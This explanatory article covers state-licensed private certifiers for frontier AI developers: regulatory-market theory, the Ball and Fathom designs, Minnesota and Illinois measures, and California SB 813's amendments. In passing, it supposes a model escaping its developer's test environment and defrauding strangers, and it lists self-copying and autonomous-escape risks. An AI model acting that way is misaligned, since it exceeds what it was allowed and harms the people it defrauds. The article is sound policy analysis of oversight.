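# State-authorized private certifiers for frontier AI developers

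## What a state-authorized private certifier is

A state-authorized private certifier is a private organization that a government has licensed to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's safety practices, or its models, are good enough. A public office, called the authorizing body, grants the license and can revoke it. A developer that passes usually gets a better position in court if someone later sues over harm from its product, but sometimes it gets only a seal that customers may trust.

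Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law defines the term differently. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), Illinois counts a model as frontier if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The 2025 versions of California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) called the certifier a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO), while the laws and bills of 2026 call it an independent verification organization (IVO). The authorizing body also varies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's first version, names the state attorney general. Under a pilot program described by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a state department may approve up to five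 certifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give the authorizing role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

### The problem it answers

Legislatures and agencies know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and the models change while lawmakers are still drafting rules. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) use the term "technical deficit" for governments' difficulty in turning legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. They argue that handing this work to industry would create a "democratic deficit", because many of the choices are about values, such as how much risk to public health to accept for how much efficiency, and a company's engineers are not accountable to voters. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a frontier developer that the scheme would regulate.

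Faster legislatures would not fully solve this. Hadfield and Clark point out that designers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that the model's internal rules come from training rather than from a programmer. Even the developer therefore does not fully understand what it is selling, and a statute that lists forbidden features will presumably miss a lot.

Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to turn the idea into bills, starts from much the same diagnosis. Its statement of purpose, *Approach*, adds that private companies have too little incentive to align their interests with the public's. Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a GPT-4-era essay, describes how, as a result, some companies might take weak precautions or let good ones fall out of date, and how competition might then loosen the practices of firms that would have been careful on their own.

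### What transparency laws leave unchecked

Developers do not judge themselves in complete privacy any more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for the developers it covers:

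- publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how the company handles catastrophic risks;
- post a report before making a new frontier model available to others;
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- report critical safety incidents.

The act also protects whistleblowers, and New York's RAISE Act imposes a broadly similar set of obligations.

The developer writes all of these documents itself. It sets the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, assesses its own models against them and drafts the public account. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also lets it redact parts of that account when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.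 The attorney general can enforce the act, but would mostly have to learn of a violation from the company, an employee or an accident.

Cooley notes that neither California's act nor New York's requires an independent audit. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an earlier version of California's SB 53 that would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general. Illinois adopted an independent audit requirement in 2026 that takes effect in 2028. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) called it the only one in any US AI law.

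An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the statute. But a company could follow its framework exactly and still pose too much danger because the framework is too weak. The more ambitious certifier schemes try to have someone outside the company answer the harder question of whether the framework keeps the danger acceptably low.

### The law behind the certificate

Tort liability is the duty to pay for injury or damage wrongfully caused to others, and it is enforced through private lawsuits. The most relevant tort here is negligence, which means failing to be as careful as a court expects. That expected level of caution is called the standard of care. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", and other states have comparable rules. Someone who sues for negligence has to show, roughly, that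 the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard and thereby caused the harm.

Few people can say in advance what level of care the law requires of a frontier developer. A jury might decide, years after a release, that skipping a particular test was unreasonable. A certificate is partly meant to settle that question beforehand.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, liability has two main effects. It gives injured people some recourse, and it makes others more careful because they might have to pay damages. Legal protection for certified developers affects both, so its strength matters a great deal. The proposals use four legal devices, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

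- A **safe harbor** bars certain lawsuits against a company that meets stated conditions.
- An **affirmative defense** is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it, even if the plaintiff's case is otherwise sound.
- A **rebuttable presumption** is something a court takes as true until the other side brings evidence against it.
- **Admissible evidence** is material that a judge or jury may consider, and to which they may give as much or as little weight as they see fit.

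SB 813 began with the second of these and became law with something close to the fourth.

### One developer, from application to revocation

Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), a bill introduced in March, contains the fullest version of the cycle. A hypothetical developer, Larch, has a new model that writes and repairs software. Larch's lawyers worry about what happens if criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers.

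Before Larch can apply for certification, the state must license a certifier. Quill, a hypothetical certifier, files a plan with Minnesota's commissioner of commerce, naming the risks it wants to certify against, such as help with cyberattacks and encouragement of self-harm. For each risk, Quill must define an acceptable level, choose measurable indicators, set targets for them and explain where the data will come from. The plan must also cover what Quill will require of developers, how it will audit them, when it will withdraw a certificate, and who funds Quill. The commissioner may license Quill only after finding that it is independent and that its plan is adequate. If the plan is adequate for cyberattacks but not for self-harm, Quill gets a license for cyberattacks alone.

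Larch now applies voluntarily, since the bill does not require anyone to seek verification. The bill contains no application procedure for developers, so Quill's plan determines the process. Larch would presumably submit its governance policies, its own test results and its incident records. Quill then examines the model, perhaps with help from a security vendor, an outside firm that specializes in finding weaknesses. Quill also checks whether Larch monitors risks after release, trains its staff and protects whistleblowers.

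The rest of the certifier's work depends on assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, because it is still very hard to build tests that measure what the assessor wants to measure.

Suppose Quill finds that the model produces working attack code too readily. It prescribes a correction, checks that Larch has made it, and issues the certificate, which the bill calls a "verification." The certificate covers this model and this risk. Quill's annual report must list the models it has verified, and the commissioner must post a redacted copy online.

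Minnesota's bill sets no expiry date for certificates, but Quill has to keep monitoring, and Larch has to disclose any new risk that arises when it modifies the model. The first version of SB 813 instead required each certifier's plan to specify how long a certificate would last and how large an update could be before the developer needed a new one. Under a rule like that, Larch would need a new examination on a fixed date, or sooner if it retrained the model heavily.

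Quill may revise its tests as the technology improves, and each revision takes effect as soon as Quill notifies the commissioner. The commissioner then has six months to reject it. If the commissioner rejects it, Quill has 30 days to fix its plan and determine whether it must reassess models it judged under the old version.

Suppose that in August criminals use the model to attack a hospital. Quill orders a correction, Larch fails to make it, and in September Quill revokes the certificate, as the bill requires. In October a second hospital suffers the same kind of attack, and both hospitals sue. Larch starts the first case with a rebuttable presumption against liability, because its certificate was in force on the day of the injury and covered that risk. It has no presumption in the second case, so the court applies ordinary negligence law. Larch would also have no presumption if a family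 sued over a self-harm case from August, because Quill never had a license for that risk.

Quill could also lose its license. The commissioner must revoke a certifier's license if a model it verified causes material harm of the type the certifier undertook to prevent, but may first give the certifier a chance to correct the problem. The presumption depends on verification "by a licensed IVO at the time" of the injury, which suggests that Quill's other clients would lose their protection if Quill lost its license. However, the bill has no separate rule on this point, and a court might read it differently.

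### How it differs from its neighbors

Under self-regulation, no outsider has the power to refuse approval. A company writes its own safety policy, tests itself against it, and can rewrite the policy when it becomes inconvenient. It may invite outside testers, but it chooses them, and their verdict has no government backing.

Licensing by a public agency is at the other end of the range. Government staff decide on each product, and a company typically cannot sell without their approval. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for something close to this in June 2026. In the passages that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he takes the Federal Aviation Administration as the model and wants government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous system. His plan would still leave much of the testing to qualified third parties,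 so both arrangements can use private testers. Under licensing, however, the agency decides on each model, while a certifier scheme leaves that decision to a private certifier chosen by the authorizing body.

Certification is voluntary under some proposals and compulsory under others, so voluntariness does not always distinguish it from agency licensing. Minnesota's bill and California's law leave developers free to stay out. Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy the services of a licensed private regulator, and the FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to retain a certifier.

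State-authorized certification most closely resembles the ordinary audit that a developer arranges for itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessors who check a safety conclusion by a different method or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Such audits can be valuable, but no official has vetted the assessor, and a good result brings no special legal status. A bad result may still come up in court, and Cooley warns its clients that findings from the Illinois audits could become evidence in litigation. The FRONTIER Act would use both audits and certification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out an annual compliance audit for large developers and, for very large ones, a licensed certifier's continuing assessment of whether their precautions are adequate.

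California's enacted law creates something between a certifier and an auditor. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing risk. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements. The law provides for audits and reports but not for a certificate as such, and in a lawsuit an audit under its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law mainly keeps one part of the original idea, which is that the state decides who is competent to be an examiner.

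Groups that usually disagree have taken the same side in this dispute. Some market-minded policy writers favor licensed certifiers, including Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the FRONTIER Act. Several AI safety groups backed the 2026 version of SB 813, though one, Encode, made its support conditional on amendments. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the 2025 version. Industry associations opposed the bill in both years, and in Illinois the trade association NetChoice (2026) testified against the audit mandate.

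## The designs by Hadfield and Clark, Ball, and Fathom

The American bills draw on a small body of writing by people who mostly know one another. Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, before she turned to AI. She and Clark applied the idea to AI in a December 2019 draft. They circulated another draft in 2023 and published the finished article in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, published a voluntary version in 2025. Fathom drew on both proposals to write model legislation, a template that lawmakers in any state can introduce as a bill.

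Clark and Ball had an interest in the result. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield recalls in *Private Governance*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he was policy director at OpenAI when they wrote the 2019 draft. Ball wrote his proposal while he was a fellow at Fathom, a consulting role he announced in *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He later disclosed that Fathom might pursue similar policies in the states, and said that he had neither drafted nor reviewed any bill.

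### Regulatory markets

Hadfield explains the scheme using the example of factory smoke. Under traditional regulation, government tells each factory which scrubber to install in its smokestack. Under performance-based regulation, government limits how much pollution the smokestack may emit, and the factory works out how to stay below the limit. A regulatory market keeps the government's limit but gives the choice of method to an independent firm, which the factory has to hire.

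Hadfield and Clark call the certifying firm a "private regulator". The name is fair, since besides certifying its clients, the firm could write rules for them, monitor them and, with the government's authorization, fine them.

Government first chooses outcomes for a field. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident that the roads are safe. Would-be certifiers apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the field must contract with a licensed certifier, but it can choose which one and switch later. Government keeps measuring results after it grants licenses. For example, it might calculate how much one certifier's clients contribute to road accidents, or try to hack into drones that another certifier oversees. If a certifier does badly, government can attach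 conditions to its license, suspend it or revoke it.

Certifiers in this market compete on method and cost. Hadfield and Clark say that certifiers do not compete on quality, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to get and keep a license. The design depends on this claim, which holds only if the government can tell whether a certifier has achieved the outcome. That seems realistic for road accidents, which are frequent and easy to count. It is harder for the disasters people fear from frontier models, most of which have never happened.

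Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models concerns biological weapons. The government would first announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies, which attack a model's safeguards to see what it can be made to do. It would also set a date by which every frontier developer, including those that release their models openly, must have a paid contract with one of these companies. A group of experts would then judge the applicants against a general principle. The principle is roughly that a certifier's testing must justify high confidence that even the best available attacks on a model would not make non-state actors better at producing the toxins on an official US list of bioterror threats.

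The experts would decide what "high confidence" means and what counts as the best available attack. They would give early guidance to companies planning to apply, rule on the first group of applicants, and re-examine the successful ones fairly often at the start. Over time, more exact requirements or numerical measures might replace the general principle. Hadfield and Clark expect the first certifiers to come from existing testing organizations. The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research already do testing for developers, and such groups might raise much larger donations or become companies.

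Hadfield and Clark describe this target as an outcome, but it differs from an accident rate because nobody can count the attacks that a certifier has prevented. The experts would be judging whether the certifier's tests are good, so the promise that certifiers won't compete on quality depends on how well the experts can tell strong red-teaming from weak.

Hadfield and Clark favor a market mainly because it would attract investment in oversight tools. They think AI will need tools about as sophisticated as AI itself, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's models are behaving. In their view, governments are bad at inventing such tools and would remain so even if they hired top engineers. Developers do invent them, but to meet goals chosen by their own managers. A legal duty to buy oversight would create paying customers for private oversight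 firms, and investors could then back several competing approaches. Part of the safety work that developers now do internally would move to these firms.

They also hope the market would be international. In their illustration, seven certifiers check whether facial recognition works equally well for different demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's outputs, and one uses jury-like panels of human reviewers. Country A licenses all seven. Country B doesn't trust the panels and licenses only the other six. Country C doubts that checking the training data is enough and licenses only the four that look at results. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, but one that hires a training-data auditor can't sell in Country C.

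This does not require a treaty on technical standards, and each country can keep its own definition of fairness. Hadfield describes a similar arrangement that already exists for medical devices. About five countries, including the United States and Canada, have different quality standards but share a list of approved auditors, so a manufacturer needs only one audit to sell in all of them.

The article is frank about what could go wrong, and its warnings amount to a list of conditions:

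- The field must have enough companies to keep several certifiers in business. With only two or three developers, Hadfield and Clark write, a competitive market would be difficult to sustain.
- Companies must be able to switch certifiers cheaply, and certifiers must not collude. Government may need to cap each certifier's share of the market.
- Certifiers must stay independent of their clients.
- Government must have the money and in-house expertise to check the certifiers' results, and must be willing to take licenses away.
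- Government must also hold back after a well-publicized accident. If legislators start dictating technical details, companies may stop taking their certifiers seriously.

Frontier AI fits the first condition badly, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An international market would help a little by adding foreign developers as customers. The small number of developers also weakens one of the article's arguments for the scheme, that government could watch five or ten certifiers instead of, say, a thousand companies, because there might be about as many certifiers as developers at the frontier. The case for certifiers would then depend on their being more expert or more inventive than an agency.

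### Ball's voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, names Hadfield and Clark's article as one of his largest sources of inspiration. Hadfield and Clark want officials to state their goals and leave the method to others, but in his earlier essay Ball doubted that anyone could yet define those goals except in the vaguest terms. He argued that government should generally avoid pursuing objectives it cannot define, and he wanted private organizations to experiment first. Government might later write their best practices into law, or simply supervise the organizations that had worked well.

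His design has seven elements.

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private certifiers. They must have technical and legal credibility and must have shown that they are independent of the industry.
2. Developers may opt in. The certifier publishes technical standards for safety and security, certifies developers that meet them, and audits each one once a year.
3. A certified developer receives a safe harbor from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
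4. The commission periodically audits each certifier and decides whether to renew its license.
5. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer's conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The certifier can take away the protection of a developer that does not comply.
7. The commission can revoke a certifier's license for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations, and every developer that relied on that certifier then loses its protection.

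The third element is the incentive to join, which is protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of a model. If criminals used a certified Larch model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue Larch in tort unless the fifth element applied. If the model escaped from Larch's own test environment and defrauded strangers, Larch would have no protection, because no customer had misused anything. Claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes could still proceed. Ball chose this incentive because he considers tort law a poor way to govern the development of frontier models, though he would accept weaker protection than a full safe harbor.

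In an earlier version, posted on Hyperdimensional, Ball proposed a broader safe harbor, from all tort liability in the state that passed the law. On its face, this would have covered the escaped model too. He called the offer "all upside" for developers because a company that disliked its certifier could leave at any time and lose only the shield. A reader might reply that injured people would bear the losses, since they could no longer sue over ordinary carelessness. The paper's version reduces this problem but does not remove it.

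#### The company, not the model

Many proposals for frontier AI apply to models above some threshold, often set by the amount of computation used in training. Ball thinks these thresholds become outdated quickly. A model at today's frontier will be ordinary before long, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller firms that may not be able to comply. A threshold can also fail to cover frontier models. Many existing definitions left out the "reasoning" models that developers built through large amounts of additional training after the main run, though these models were plainly at the frontier.

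He also doubts that "the model" will remain a stable thing to certify. Developers already change their models almost weekly, sometimes just to add a feature or fix a bug, and researchers are working on models that would learn continuously. So his certifier examines the company. Its review could cover every model the company builds, including those it uses only internally, as well as its research practices and general approach to safety and security.

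Ball's proposal certifies a whole company, while Minnesota's bill provided a certificate for one model and one risk. Certifying the company avoids having to decide how large an update must be before the developer needs a new certificate, and it also covers models that never go on sale. But a company-wide certificate is weaker evidence about any particular product, and a court might want to know about the product that did the damage.

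#### Why the commission cannot write rules

A federal version of Ball's commission might include the heads of the government's science and standards offices, with other members appointed by Congress and the president. Ball would give the commission what he calls "significant and narrow" powers. It could license certifiers, investigate them and the companies they certify, and revoke licenses, but it would not have broad authority to make rules. When a certifier applied, the commission would consider little except whether the applicant was technically able to do what it promised. The statute would forbid it to consider anything outside the harms the safe harbor covers. If lawmakers wanted certifiers to address algorithmic bias, for example, they would have to offer protection from civil rights claims in return.

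Part of his reason is the usual worry about regulatory capture, that officials often know less than the companies they regulate and end up deferring to them. But Ball is at least as worried about pressure from the many other organized groups whose income AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. A single regulator with wide powers would give them all one place to lobby. They might ask for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with professional work. They would have less to gain from lobbying a commission that cannot write rules. Ball accepts that these groups have a right to argue for their interests, but thinks such disputes belong in legislatures.

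Ball extends the argument to government regulators in general, asking why nearly everyone assumes that a monopoly should provide regulation if it is a valuable service. He gives several practical reasons for preferring private bodies. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he expects good oversight of AI to need AI. They may also be short of money even when both parties support their work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which uses legacy computer systems to enforce US export controls on AI chips and, he says, has too little funding. Developers may also need to share sensitive safety information, and sharing it directly could raise antitrust problems. He thinks they would trust a neutral private body more than a regulator that might use the information against them. He does not claim that government is uniquely unable to hire experts, and notes that the British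 and American AI safety institutes had hired able staff.

The concern about funding seems to apply to Ball's commission too. It would be a government agency, and it would need skilled staff to audit certifiers and to notice when one was ignoring violations. A legislature that underfunds an export-control bureau could just as easily underfund the commission. Hadfield and Clark admit that their own scheme has this problem. They expect it to perhaps lower the cost of public oversight, but not to free it from budget politics.

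In Hadfield and Clark's design, officials who answer to voters decide how much risk is acceptable. Because Ball's design bans rulemaking, each certifier decides how much prevention is enough. The statute would give certifiers only the goal of trying to prevent the kinds of injury and property damage that lead to tort claims. Ball suggests that lawmakers could set numerical targets later, once they have data on real incidents. Until then, much of what Hadfield and Clark call the democratic deficit would remain.

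#### Early reactions

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, commented on Ball's blog version in a shared online document. Ball answered some of the comments, and Brundage then opened the document for anyone to read and join in. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage writes that the plan has "a lot of appealing properties" and deserves a serious hearing, partly because it might be politically feasible. The two discussed its finer points without reaching a conclusion. Brundage said his comments were quick reactions rather than a settled opinion, and after Ball's replies he was unsure he still agreed with all of them. The exchange is therefore better evidence of early interest in the proposal than of its strengths and weaknesses.

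Anton Leicht, another policy writer, agreed with Ball's general vision of AI developing through a market with light government intervention. But in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* he saw limits to the proposal where AI becomes transformative, where governments treat AI as a security matter, and in the role the proposal gives to liability.

### How Fathom turned the ideas into bills

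Fathom was about a year old when its co-founder Andrew Freedman joined Hadfield on the podcast. Freedman had earlier run Colorado's introduction of legal marijuana. Officials there had not foreseen the problems with edible products and had to change the rules as they went, and he concluded that rules for a new industry need constant revision. His co-founder Bri Treece had been chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, according to CSIS's *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*.

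According to Freedman, Fathom began with polls and meetings rather than a policy. Almost everyone it spoke to wanted some governance of AI, but most doubted that heavy rules from above would work and did not want to leave the matter to developers either. Fathom looked for a third approach and found Hadfield's work and Ball's. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers, describes Fathom's model legislation as a conversion of Ball's version. The voluntary participation and legal incentive do follow Ball's design, but the role of government is closer to the one in Hadfield and Clark's.

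Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, describe the finished model, which follows much the same steps as Minnesota's bill. Government chooses the outcomes it cares about, which might concern biological risk, child safety, self-harm or models that copy themselves without permission. Several certifiers compete for licenses to verify each outcome. Government can revoke a license if the certifier's plan was misleading, the certifier has lost its independence, or technology has made its methods obsolete.

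Hadfield originally wanted to require companies to buy oversight, and she still presents that as the full version of her idea. She accepts a voluntary scheme because a government cannot sensibly order companies to hire approved certifiers when hardly any exist. It can, however, offer companies a benefit for hiring one, and a market may grow in response. Freedman makes a similar point about Underwriters Laboratories, the private body whose "UL" mark appears on electrical goods. It began by inspecting exhibits for fire risk at a world's fair in the late nineteenth century. By his account, its standards took about a hundred years to start entering the law, and he doesn't think AI allows that much time.

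The benefits of verification for developers are mostly legal. A bill introduced in Ohio would give a verified developer a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers could charge verified developers less, and that governments and large companies could refuse to buy from developers without verification. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also mentions the value of a signal that customers trust.

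Freedman likes the legal incentive because it forces companies to be realistic about danger. Developers who are sure that nobody will sue them over a certain harm won't pay for a certificate against it, so certifiers will concentrate on harms that matter more. But the likelihood of lawsuits is an imperfect guide to how serious a harm is. Victims may be unable to trace an injury to a particular model, and a very large catastrophe might cause more damage than a company could pay for. Developers would have little reason to seek certificates for such risks, even though the government had chosen them as outcomes.

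Hadfield and Freedman argue in their essay that only government can set baselines that apply to everyone, and that voluntary standards bind only those who opt in. Yet their own regulatory model is voluntary, so a careless developer could stay out and risk being sued. They seem to be relying on insurers and buyers to make staying out expensive. That may work for companies that sell to banks and hospitals, but less well for a company that gives its AI model away.

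| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory: companies must hire a licensed certifier | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who sets outcomes | Government, as numbers or principles | The statute, which names only broad types of harm; lawmakers may add targets later | Government, for each risk |
| Who writes the technical standards | Competing certifiers | Competing certifiers | Competing certifiers, in plans that government reviews |
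| What the developer gains | Compliance with the law, and access to places where its certifier has a license | Safe harbor from tort claims over misuse by others | A stronger position in court and a trusted signal; possibly cheaper insurance and easier sales |

The three designs agree on who should write the technical standards but on little else. Fathom's certifiers would verify AI systems, rather than whole companies as in Ball's design. Fathom also dropped mandatory participation, which the FRONTIER Act restores for the very largest developers.

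Hadfield has continued to work with Fathom. In February 2026 she gave the opening address at its Paris workshop on certifiers, which Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* summarizes. By then Ball had moved on to a different kind of bill.

### What Ball has proposed since

After publishing his paper on private governance, Ball helped write the White House's AI Action Plan. In October 2025 he published a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, and argued for it in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025), an essay calling for federal law to override some state rules on AI.

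The draft relies mainly on disclosure. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years would have to publish a safety and security framework similar to the one California's SB 53 requires, including when the company would stop training or releasing a model. Developers of language models designed for children, and developers with 25 million or more monthly users whose products minors might foreseeably use, would have to publish a second document describing how their models are supposed to behave. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these duties. In return, for three years, states could not impose new obligations on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure requirements and mental health.

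The spending threshold reflects Ball's preference for regulating companies rather than models, but little else from the private governance paper remains. The sections on developers' duties create no licensed certifiers and no safe harbor. Certifiers appear only in a provision that requires each framework to explain when and how the developer will use independent third parties, which may include verification organizations recognized by state or federal law. A company could presumably comply by writing that it has no plans to use any.

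The draft is also more favorable to lawsuits. It would have Congress declare that tort law is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to govern fast-changing AI. Six months earlier, Ball had called tort law ill-suited to frontier AI development. The two statements are compatible because the paper compared tort law with private certifiers, while the draft compares it with fixed rules and licensing. But the draft would leave developers exposed to the lawsuits from which Ball had wanted to protect them. Its only concession to developers is an instruction that courts consider who had practical control of an AI system when the harm occurred. This might help a developer whose customer had misused a model, though the provision expressly creates no defense.

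Ball may still support certifiers. The draft would let states keep licensing them, at least outside the four areas, and AI Frontiers still counts him among the idea's leading supporters. It reports that he compares the arrangement to bank supervision. The comparison fits his focus on companies, since a bank supervisor examines how an institution manages its risks as a whole and does not approve each loan.

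Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. He told Axios that he would work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). The team's work includes proposals for legislation, according to the Revolving Door Project's profile *Dean Ball*. Like Clark, Ball now works for a developer that a certifier would examine.

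## California's SB 813 from introduction to law

When Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Pleasanton, introduced SB 813 on February 21, 2025, it would have required occupational therapists to keep client records for ten years instead of seven. On March 26 he replaced the whole text with a scheme for certifying AI. Over the next seventeen months, he and several committees repeatedly changed which public body would run the scheme and the legal effect a certificate or audit would have in court. The successive versions differ as follows.

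| Text | Public body in charge | Certifier | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney general | MRO | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Attorney general | MRO | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | New commission under the Government Operations Agency | IVO | None |
| June 16, 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, with a new commission | IVO | None |
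| July 2, 2026 | The same | IVO | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| August 24 and 26, 2026 (signed September 9) | Government Operations Agency | IVO | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

All of these versions covered AI models and systems in general, not only those of frontier developers. The maker of a simple scheduling assistant could have sought certification, as could Anthropic or OpenAI.

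### The attorney general's version

In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards and would have created a state body to oversee them. Newsom vetoed it. McNerney offered SB 813 as a "third-way" model, in which private experts would write the standards and the state would accredit the experts. His launch announcement, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, noted that a week earlier a working group formed at Newsom's request had called for third-party assessments of AI. It also included praise from Hadfield and Ball. Fathom was the bill's sponsor, California's term for an outside group that promotes a bill a legislator has agreed to carry.

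Under the March text, the attorney general had to designate at least one MRO. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing models and for dealing with the serious risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or leave the developer's systems. The attorney general would judge whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" and could reject it but not edit it. Some opponents pointed out that the duty to designate someone seemed to apply even if no applicant was good enough.

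A designation would last three years. The attorney general could end it early on any of five grounds:

- the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the MRO systematically failed to follow its plan;
- the MRO lost its independence from the AI industry;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- a model or application it had certified caused significant harm.

SB 813 would have given certified developers a strong defense against lawsuits. If criminals had used a certified Larch model to attack a hospital and the hospital had sued, Larch could have defeated the claim by proving that the certificate was in force on the day of the attack, unless the hospital showed that Larch had done wrong on purpose. Ball's paper had also denied protection to reckless, deceitful and grossly negligent developers, so the bill's exception was much narrower. Defendants other than developers could have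 used the defense too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. The committee concluded that if a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the system's developer liable.

Fathom and 21 individuals, including academics and civil society experts, supported the 2025 bill. Seven organizations opposed it: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Attorneys of California, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity Action.

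The opponents objected for different reasons. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to work through established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers. The Consumer Attorneys argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, so the defense would help only where the standards were bad. The last three groups on the list wrote jointly to ask McNerney to remove the liability shield, and said it would be best simply to require AI developers to accept regulation.

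Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautiously supported the affirmative-defense version from a free-market position. It favored the voluntary approach but warned of a legal risk if MROs ever gained enforcement powers. It cited FINRA, the private body that oversees US securities brokers. According to the foundation, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA had overstepped by expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. The March text gave MROs no comparable power, since a company that lost its certificate could keep selling its product.

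The Judiciary Committee's analysis described the legal protection as "near total immunity", and McNerney agreed to weaken it. Under the amended bill, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence. Plaintiffs already need evidence of carelessness to win a negligence case, so this was a much smaller benefit. The presumption also covered only developers, so the driving-system buyer would not receive it.

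Other amendments directed the attorney general to set minimum requirements for plans and conflict-of-interest rules for MROs, and allowed the office to charge MROs fees. They also specified that MROs would certify particular models and applications rather than companies, which the March text had left unclear. Ball had recommended certifying companies instead. The committee approved the bill on April 29 by 10 votes to 0, with three members not voting.

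SB 813 then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost. According to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB813* (2026), the committee placed it on the suspense file, a holding list for costly bills, on May 12 and kept it there on May 23. That stopped the bill for the year, but McNerney could revive it in January because California's legislative sessions last two years.

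### How the presumption disappeared

On January 5, 2026, McNerney amended the bill to remove the section containing the presumption and put no other legal benefit in its place. The amendments also deleted the bill's opening findings, which included the claim that "Reducing litigation risk encourages investment and fosters innovation."

Neither the amended text nor the Senate's analysis that month gives a reason for the changes. The bill's history lists them as author's amendments, which means McNerney offered them himself and no committee had voted to impose them. His motives have to be inferred, and two seem plausible.

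One possible explanation is opposition to the shield. The Consumer Attorneys and the three advocacy groups had attacked it, and the Judiciary Committee's analysis had argued at length that immunity would make companies less careful. But those criticisms concerned the affirmative defense. The same committee had accepted the presumption with no votes against, so McNerney did not obviously need to give it up as well.

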